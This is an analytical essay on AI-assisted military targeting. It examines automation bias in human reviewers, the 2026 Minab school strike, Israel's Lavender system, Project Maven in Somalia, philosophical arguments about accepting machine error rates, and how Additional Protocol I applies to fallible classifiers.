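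Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure may be misleading, because many of the "rejections" may be cadets keeping an answer that was already right. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 or so easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce, so they apparently include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

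Rejecting good information can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew disregarded correct information from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

The cadets may have done better than civilians because of their training, but the study can't establish this, because the cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey and the researchers had tested the civilians three years earlier. The experiment also made good review easier in one respect. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an operator who sees a box marked "launcher" from the start has no independent first impression.

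The AI in the experiment was also wrong half the time, and an army would be unlikely to use a classifier that bad. People may check a more accurate one less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested.

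### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

People are more likely to miss something if they seldom see it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 57 students sorted pictures of white blood cells after learning what share was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share rose, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

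Part of this habit is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices a detail that is three times as common in pictures with a wrong label as in pictures with a right one. The detail raises the chance of an error from 50% to 75% if half of all labels are wrong, but only from 1% to about 3% if one label in 100 is wrong. In the second case, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve the target. But if a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, as in the earlier example, a 3% chance of error is reason enough to hold fire. Reviewers in this position need to act on doubts that will usually turn out to be unfounded, which is hard to keep up for hours.

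Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues took majority votes among seven students, and at 10% the groups missed even more cancerous cells than individuals did. If three people each have a chance p of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote is more accurate than the average reviewer only if that reviewer is right more than half the time. If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls to 48.5% if each reviewer is right only 49% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

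Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the misses in a study of 290 people using an app for labeling medical images. One in five of the cells shown was always cancerous, but the researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the pictures that came with feedback on the right answer. People missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was half than when it was a fifth, but they also raised more false alarms.

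Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped too. When a fifth of the feedback pictures were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other groups gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected for bias, first for each person and then for the group, using pictures with known answers. Those groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones.

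An army could borrow the method by mixing known errors into the reviewers' queue, as long as nobody can fire at the planted cases. Reviewers would then see mistakes more often, and their supervisors would learn how many they miss. How much this would help is uncertain, because students and app users looking at cells are a poor stand-in for trained analysts looking at vehicles. However, machine errors may be far rarer than one in ten.

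### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes a September investigation by Bloomberg, they were two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials told reporters that an internal inquiry had found American forces responsible.

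Counts of the dead differ. NDTV reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* says Iranian authorities counted at least 156 dead, and independent counts put the number of children killed at about 120.

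The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An Amnesty International analysis, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A satellite picture from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and markings for children's games. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

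The main American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, explains that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to that database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

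The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But based on the other evidence, pictures taken in 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The officials may have had older pictures than the newspaper reported, or they may have failed to recognize what was in them.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. The Minab site entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it, and confidence that it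 was a military site stayed high throughout.

The number of reviewers would have mattered more if they had used different information. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing an outdated record and check independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. They will all miss it far more often if they rely on the same record and the same old pictures.

Two further checks, both optional, could have brought in new information. One is target vetting, in which staff examine the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The other is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Officials told Bloomberg that none of these specialists looked at the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of their posts. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) says the team at Central Command,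 which runs American operations in the region, had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one.

### Whether people or software failed in Minab

Early suspicion fell on AI. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Hegseth whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had played a role.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported on 18 March that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the strike. They said the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades, and that the analysts had missed changes to the compound or failed to record them. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already has on file. Albergotti argues that software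 would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

Those sources also said that reviewers normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which gives them a later chance to catch an error. If something seems odd, they can have image-recognition software compare old and new satellite pictures. Nobody has established whether they did so for Minab. A reviewer with only outdated material would have had little reason to request the comparison.

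In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law scholar Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after a misidentification. These cases support the view that armies make such mistakes without anything like Maven, but they don't show whether Maven makes the mistakes more or less likely.

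Bloomberg's September report put more emphasis on the software. More than two dozen current and former officials described a series of preventable failures, including old intelligence, haste and cuts to civilian-protection staff. They also said some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

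According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that other people were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, and other people may then have checked it less carefully because they thought the software would check it. If so, this was a kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test. Participants in those experiments could follow a wrong recommendation, but they never faced a problem that the machine had failed to flag. Palantir's reply does not rule this out, because users can rely on a check that the company never promised. *AI-Enabled Targeting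 and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

Speed is the clearest way Maven could have contributed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. At the same error rate, more strikes mean more wrongful ones, and a faster pace leaves reviewers less time to check each target.

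Minab is not a known case of image misclassification, because no public evidence shows that a classifier labeled a picture of the school as a military building. Nor does any show that AI chose the school on its own. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. Members of Congress were still asking for the findings on 8 October. A week later, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the elections on 3 November.

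For cases like Minab, the error rate in the formula at the start of this section therefore needs to include wrong records as well as wrong labels. A better image classifier would lower that rate only if someone used it to check the records.

### Israel's Lavender system

An earlier dispute about rushed review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected militants in Gaza. It assesses people from intelligence data rather than recognizing objects in pictures, but its reviewers also have to check a long list of machine suggestions.

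In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some said they had spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews took seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

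If the officers' account is right, more time alone would not have made the check effective. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and 95 of those 100 are men. Checking that each target is a man removes five errors and leaves 95, whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision came earlier, when commanders chose how sure they needed to be that someone was a militant. A lower threshold puts more wrong names on the list, so even careful reviewers will approve more of them.

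### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time to check each target. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. If software prepares targets ten times as fast and the army keeps the same reviewers, they have a tenth as much time for each target. An air-defense crew may have no way to get more time, but the United States chose when to start the war with Iran. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack that leaves no time to plan.

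Extra time helps only if reviewers can learn something the machine did not use. To check a classifier's label, they could look at the original picture before seeing the label, or at a picture from another sensor. To check a fixed site, they could look at a recent satellite picture and search public sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier research found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people verify the machine's output independently. The research also found that poorly designed explanations can increase misplaced trust.

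Software can do some of this checking. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag sites for a person to review. An enemy could exploit such a check by listing a headquarters as a school, so a conflict between sources should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic decision to strike or spare the site.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop an attack. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organization, not the operator's psychology. Commanders are also most likely to skip optional checks when they are in a hurry.

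A rule that lets any one reviewer stop an attack can catch far more errors than a majority vote. If three reviewers each catch 49% of errors independently, at least one of them catches 87%. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of real targets, together they reject 14%. An army that adopts this rule has to either accept missing more real targets or give reviewers a quick way to settle their doubts.

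An army could test whether any of these measures work by planting known errors in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, then by the rule of three they probably miss fewer than 5% of similar errors. Without planted errors, an army whose software is wrong once in 100 targets would have to review about 6,000 targets to encounter 60 errors, and it might never learn about the ones its reviewers missed.

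## Whether making fewer errors than people is enough

Reviewers miss some of a machine's errors, but people who choose targets themselves also make mistakes. On the comparative view, an army should therefore judge target-recognition software against the people it would replace, not against perfection. Suppose 1,000 attacks chosen by people kill 60 civilians by mistake, and 1,000 chosen by software kill 30. On this view the software is better, even if 15 of the 30 died in a bus that any soldier would have recognized.

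### The case for accepting odd errors

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots will never behave perfectly in battle but could behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. In the earlier example, where a wrongful attack was 99 times as bad as a missed target, the attack threshold was 0.99. If a missed target can only destroy a robot, and is a tenth as bad as before, the threshold rises to about 0.999. But a remotely piloted drone doesn't have to protect itself either, so this is a reason to keep soldiers out of range rather than to let software choose targets.

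Arkin also points out that robots feel no anger or fear. Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. But a classifier can have a similar weakness if it has learned to associate launchers with certain surroundings.

Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers and did the job at least as well, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He thought robots could reach this standard, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

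How demanding this test is depends on which people the machine is compared with. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* requires only that it do better than the average soldier. That standard is too low if the software replaces analysts who have hours of video and several sensors.

The United States made a related case at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) says that commanders may mistake civilians for combatants in good faith, and that AI could search long drone videos and alert them to civilians they would otherwise overlook. It also cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of American bombing until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That example shows the value of hitting the chosen target, but a precise bomb will also hit a bus that was mistaken for a military target. The point about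 video is more relevant to recognition errors, but the paper gives no error rates for people or machines.

### How often people misidentify civilians

Larry Lewis, a researcher who has analyzed civilian casualties for the US military, says misidentification is one of the main causes. In these cases, soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, and the weapon hits the people it was aimed at. Better recognition might prevent deaths of this kind, which more accurate bombs can't.

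The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 is a well-known example. American forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization and had been loading water containers. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed factors including confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law.

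A vehicle classifier would not have prevented this mistake, because the vehicle was in fact a white Toyota. People misinterpreted the driver's errands. Software that spotted the children in time might have saved them, so the Kabul strike supports giving people an additional check more than it supports replacing people with software.

Overall figures show that the human record is poor, but they don't provide an error rate. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a review found that 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians between 2007 and May 2025. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths in strikes at night or around dawn, when families are often at home with the target. The total also includes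 bystanders near correctly identified targets, and some of the later strikes may have used AI.

Arkin's evidence on soldiers is mostly about misconduct. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. The survey supports his claim that anger and stress lead to abuse, but it doesn't measure how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter.

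### Wrongful killings as an engineering risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on the total number of deaths. They start from how engineers design bridges. A bridge has to be strong enough for certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, but not for everything that could happen. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because making the bridge stronger would have taken resources better spent elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

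An autonomous weapon could have a tolerance level too. It might be permissible to use one that attacked, say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. Let r1 be the risk of wrongful death that an army of people imposes on civilians on the other side, and r2 the risk from an army that also uses autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

1. r2 must be lower than r1.
2. r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

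They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are still better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

The second condition makes Simpson and Müller's test stricter than the simple comparative view. Suppose people make 20 wrongful attacks per 1,000, a machine makes 10, and a feasible check with a second sensor would reduce the machine's number to 4. Without the check, the machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than people but still fails the test.

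### When the average falls but some people's risk rises

A lower total can hide a higher risk for some people. Simpson and Müller discuss this with an example that they take partly from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among several policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
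| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe than before for the sake of the others. Simpson and Müller consider this wrong. G also distributes risk unequally, but everyone is safer than before. They think autonomous weapons could resemble G, with soldiers who stay at home facing no risk and the other side's civilians facing a reduced risk. H would be fairer, but they argue that no such option exists for these weapons.

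Target-recognition software could turn out to resemble F instead. Suppose an army of people would expose each of a city's million residents to a 1 in 10,000 risk of wrongful death, so that 100 wrongful deaths are expected. With software, the risk falls to 1 in 50,000 for most residents. But the software tends to mistake buses with plated windows for launchers, so the 50,000 people who ride them face a risk of 1 in 1,250. The expected total falls to 59, while the bus riders' risk rises eightfold.

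A defender of the software can reply that soldiers also distribute risk unevenly, for example by suspecting young men more than old women. The defender can also argue that each resident can reasonably accept the lower average risk, but this holds only if nobody can tell in advance which vehicles the software will misread. Developers can often tell which local vehicles are missing from their training data, and the people who ride in those vehicles have good reason to reject an argument based on average risk.

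A fault shared by every copy of the software raises a similar problem, because it can cause many deaths at once. The comparative view can include those deaths like any others, but a long, clean record can make r2 look lower than it is.

### Errors that nobody expected

Machine errors can also be harder to guard against. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 video demonstration of a targeting algorithm whose maker said it could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for an error they know about. But if an infrared system mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and never did so in testing, they may have no reason to doubt the system until after the attack.

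Civilians may also be unable to foresee a classifier's errors. They can avoid carrying anything that looks like a rifle, but they can't know which pattern of light on a roof a classifier will label as a launcher. Yet human errors can be just as hard to foresee. Ahmadi had no reason to think that loading water containers would make him a target. An army can also test a classifier for unexpected errors on thousands of recorded scenes, which is harder to do with every soldier. This reduces the difference between people and machines but doesn't remove it, because the tests only cover scenes that someone has recorded or thought of.

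Some critics think it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill people, even if it makes fewer errors than a human would. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers the argument that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the people they kill. He finds that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If its users do the killing and the robot is only their tool, what counts as respect depends largely on convention, though Sparrow thinks this is enough to support a ban. Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change, as they did for artillery, which few people now consider disrespectful. They may be right that this convention will change too, but it can still matter while people hold it.

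### Who answers for an error

Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. As Simpson and Müller summarize the argument, the designers can't predict what a learning system will do, the commander doesn't control its choices, and nobody can punish a machine. Since the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

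Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but the commander who gave the child a gun is responsible for what follows. Likewise, people who deploy a machine that isn't competent to choose targets are responsible for its choices. On their account, public authorities set the tolerance level and license the weapon, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who fails in their part is to blame for the resulting deaths.

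That still leaves some deaths for which nobody is to blame, because the tolerance level allows for them. Simpson and Müller accept this and compare the weapon to a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is acceptable, because that depends on how many other people took it. The company may owe the patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong in selling the drug. Similarly, a single attack on a bus wouldn't show whether a classifier exceeds its permitted error rate. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent attacks without an error to show that fewer than one in 100 is wrongful.

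The arrangement depends on someone being able to set and check that limit. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, asked in Popular Science how anyone can guarantee accountability if a system has points of failure that no existing test could have revealed. Developers of a classifier have no list of everything that could fool it, whereas bridge engineers know that water and weight can destroy a bridge and can calculate how much it will bear. A regulator could still limit the overall error rate, as with the drug, and hold commanders responsible if they keep using the software after it exceeds the limit, but this would work only if they found out about the errors.

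Having people make the decisions doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake either. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike in Somalia killed a woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her daughter Mariam. The military admitted in 2019 that it had killed a woman and a child, but a Pentagon investigation described by the Pulitzer Center (2023) found that the attackers had followed standard procedures. When a reporter met the family in Mogadishu years later, they were still waiting for the Pentagon to contact them about an apology and compensation, according to The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*. It isn't known whether AI played any role in the Somalia strike.

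Sometimes the military can't tell whether AI helped identify a strike's target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigates the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped identify targets for that night's strikes, which hit more than 85 sites. A spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication of AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi, but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was among the strikes the technology officer had described. Al-Rawi was standing near a parked car that the strike hit, so he may have been a bystander rather than the victim of a misidentification. But without a record of what the software did, an investigator can't determine whether the engineers, the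 commander or neither was at fault.

### Half the error rate, three times the attacks

A lower error rate can also come with more wrongful attacks if the software makes attacking easier. Suppose a machine has half the error rate of people, and the army uses it for three times as many attacks:

| | People choose targets | Machine chooses targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
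| Wrongful attacks | 20 | 30 |
| Correct attacks | 980 | 2,970 |

The machine makes 1.5 times as many wrongful attacks. In general, switching to a machine reduces an army's wrongful attacks only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of attacks grows.

A defender can point to the last row. If the army needs to destroy only 980 real targets, it can stop after about 990 attacks, with ten wrongful attacks, half as many as when people identify the targets. Extra attacks might also shorten the war or replace artillery fire that would have killed more civilians. So the disagreement is largely about whether an army with a faster way to find targets will stop at the number it would otherwise have attacked.

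Statements by Maven's supporters suggest how strong the temptation could be. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war on Iran, he said, one person planned twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, his figures mean that each target took less than a thousandth of the labor. Airwars reports a more modest comparison by a former head of the US agency that runs Maven, who said that a team of 20 using the system had outperformed the cell of 2,000 people behind the 2003 invasion. The two men were evidently counting different things, and both had reason to praise Maven, but by either account preparing an attack now takes far less labor.

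Simpson and Müller's test can take this into account because r2 is the risk from the army's operations, not the error rate per attack. If the wrongful attacks in the table are equally deadly, the civilians' risk rises by half, and the machine fails the test. Simpson and Müller also say that such weapons may make going to war too easy. They call this a serious objection and don't claim to have answered it.

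### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use. It begins with the 2019 strike in Barisha on the vehicle that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. The vehicle was about 300 meters from the compound that American forces were raiding, where they had directed most of their surveillance. The Pentagon opened a second review of the strike after NPR's reporting but never released the results.

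If the survivor is right, the men were farm workers who would probably have lived had the software performed as badly as the human observers. A missed vehicle counts as an error in an accuracy test, but the miss can save lives when the people inside are civilians.

The investigation also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives its figures, which include alleged strikes and use the lowest documented death counts:

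| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. Given the number of strikes, the small rise in the share that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance.

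The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, during most of Obama's presidency American forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab only if they posed a threat to the United States. The new directive allowed them to kill anyone they judged to be a member. Bot Mutiny reports that strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used more private contractors.

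Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14% to 20%. Maven may have caused that rise, or it may have limited it if, for example, the share would have reached 30% under the new rules without Maven. The figures would be the same in both cases, so they don't show whether Maven endangered civilians or protected them. The looser rules also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so that period is a poor guide to strikes under the old rules. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

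The investigation found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But with this data, such a benefit would be as hard to detect as added harm. Maven's poor early results in unfamiliar terrain may not apply to Somalia, because developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

The history of the program shows more clearly who bore the risk. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". Those risks may have been lower for the program, but a mistaken strike would have been just as deadly for Somalis.

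### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would first require the military to record whether software found, labeled or ranked each target, and what the reviewers saw. Even investigations into civilian deaths seldom look into this. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

Investigators would also need an independent count of the people each strike killed, even when nobody complained about the strike. Official and outside counts can differ widely. The Intercept (2020) found that US Africa Command had tracked seven reports of attacks in Somalia in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but the command did not acknowledge harming any civilians there that year.

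Human and machine decisions should be compared under similar conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that a rifle may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, so its reliability depends on where soldiers use it. If software handles tanks in open desert while people handle vehicles in crowded cities, the software will look better even if it isn't. The rules for attacking also have to stay the same. If they change, researchers have to compare units that followed the same rules but received the software at different times.

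The comparison also needs many cases. Researchers would need about 2,300 attacks chosen by people and as many chosen with software to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrongful attacks from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting even a change from 14% to 20%, roughly the one in Somalia, would take about 600 strikes in each group, several times as many as took place there.

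An army could learn much of this without attacking anyone. It could have trained analysts and the software assess the same recorded scenes independently, then check both sets of answers against what investigators later established about the people and vehicles. That would show whether the analysts or the software make fewer mistakes, whether the software's mistakes fall on particular groups, and how many of them people would have caught. The test can't show how many more attacks commanders would order with the software, so the army would also have to publish the number of attacks and civilian deaths after adopting it.

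## What law and military policy require when some error is certain

The laws of war set duties for each attack, regardless of whether software kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons. The duties most relevant to a misclassified bus are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it, but the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every country.

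### What Additional Protocol I asks of a fallible classifier

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A missile launcher is military by nature, but a bus becomes a military objective only through its purpose or use, for example while it carries troops to the front. A classifier works from appearance, so it may recognize a launcher but usually can't determine how a bus is being used. Even if the label is correct, an attack may be unlawful because the crew is surrendering or because the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

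The treaty requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose. It doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption about people applied only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment.

This rule works poorly against confident gross errors. If the software scores a vehicle 0.6 for "launcher" and 0.4 for "bus", an operator who sees both numbers has an obvious reason to hold fire. But if it scores a bus with plated windows 0.995 for "launcher", as in the earlier example, the operator sees no sign of doubt, and the presumption does not apply unless someone already knows about the problem.

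The treaty also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. So the duty depends on which checks are available. If a second drone could have flown past and shown a row of passengers, relying on the first drone's label may have been unlawful, however accurate the classifier is on average. An air-defense crew with a minute to decide has fewer feasible checks than planners who have days.

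Finally, countries must determine whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no method for this review and no maximum error rate. Reviewers of a classifier therefore depend on test results, which have limits, and their review may no longer apply once the classifier is retrained.

Time pressure makes such reviews harder. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that gives Pentagon reviewers ten days to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons once they have the necessary information. That may be enough time to read a test report, but not to repeat a test that left out birds or friendly drones. The memorandum also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is real for troops under drone attack.

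### Honest mistakes and errors known as a rate

The law excuses some honest mistakes because it judges commanders by the information they had or should have obtained at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. The Soviet pursuit he expected never came, but the judges accepted that he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary. A commander who attacks a bus after careful checks all indicated that it was a launcher would have a similar defense.

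The law is less clear on errors that an army expects at a certain rate but can't foresee in any particular attack. Suppose one in 1,000 attacks prompted by a classifier is wrongful. Before each attack, the commander can be 99.9% sure that the target is lawful. But over 3,000 attacks, the army should expect three wrongful ones, and the chance of at least one is 95%.

A defender of the software can argue that knowing its error rate is not the same as knowing that a particular vehicle is a bus. Every army knows that some of its soldiers will mistake civilians for combatants, yet nobody prosecutes a general merely for sending soldiers into battle. If expecting some errors were enough to make a commander guilty, no army could lawfully fight.

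A critic can answer that the army partly chose the error rate when it set the attack threshold, and could have chosen a lower rate. The proportionality rule lets commanders accept some expected civilian deaths, but it doesn't clearly cover these deaths, because lawyers usually apply it to people near a military target, not to people the attacker mistakes for one.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one decision. If a person approves each target, each approval carries a 0.1% risk of a wrongful attack. If a commander launches a fleet of autonomous drones that will attack 3,000 objects, that single decision carries a 95% risk of at least one wrongful attack. The treaty places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't specify whether the launch is one attack or 3,000.

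Knowing where the errors occur probably matters more in law than knowing how many there are. An army that knows only that the error rate is 0.1% has no reason to doubt any particular target. Once it learns that the software mislabels buses with plated windows as launchers, it has a specific reason to check every reported launcher in a city where such buses run. An army might therefore prefer not to study its errors, but the duty to verify counts against this because it covers information the army could feasibly have obtained.

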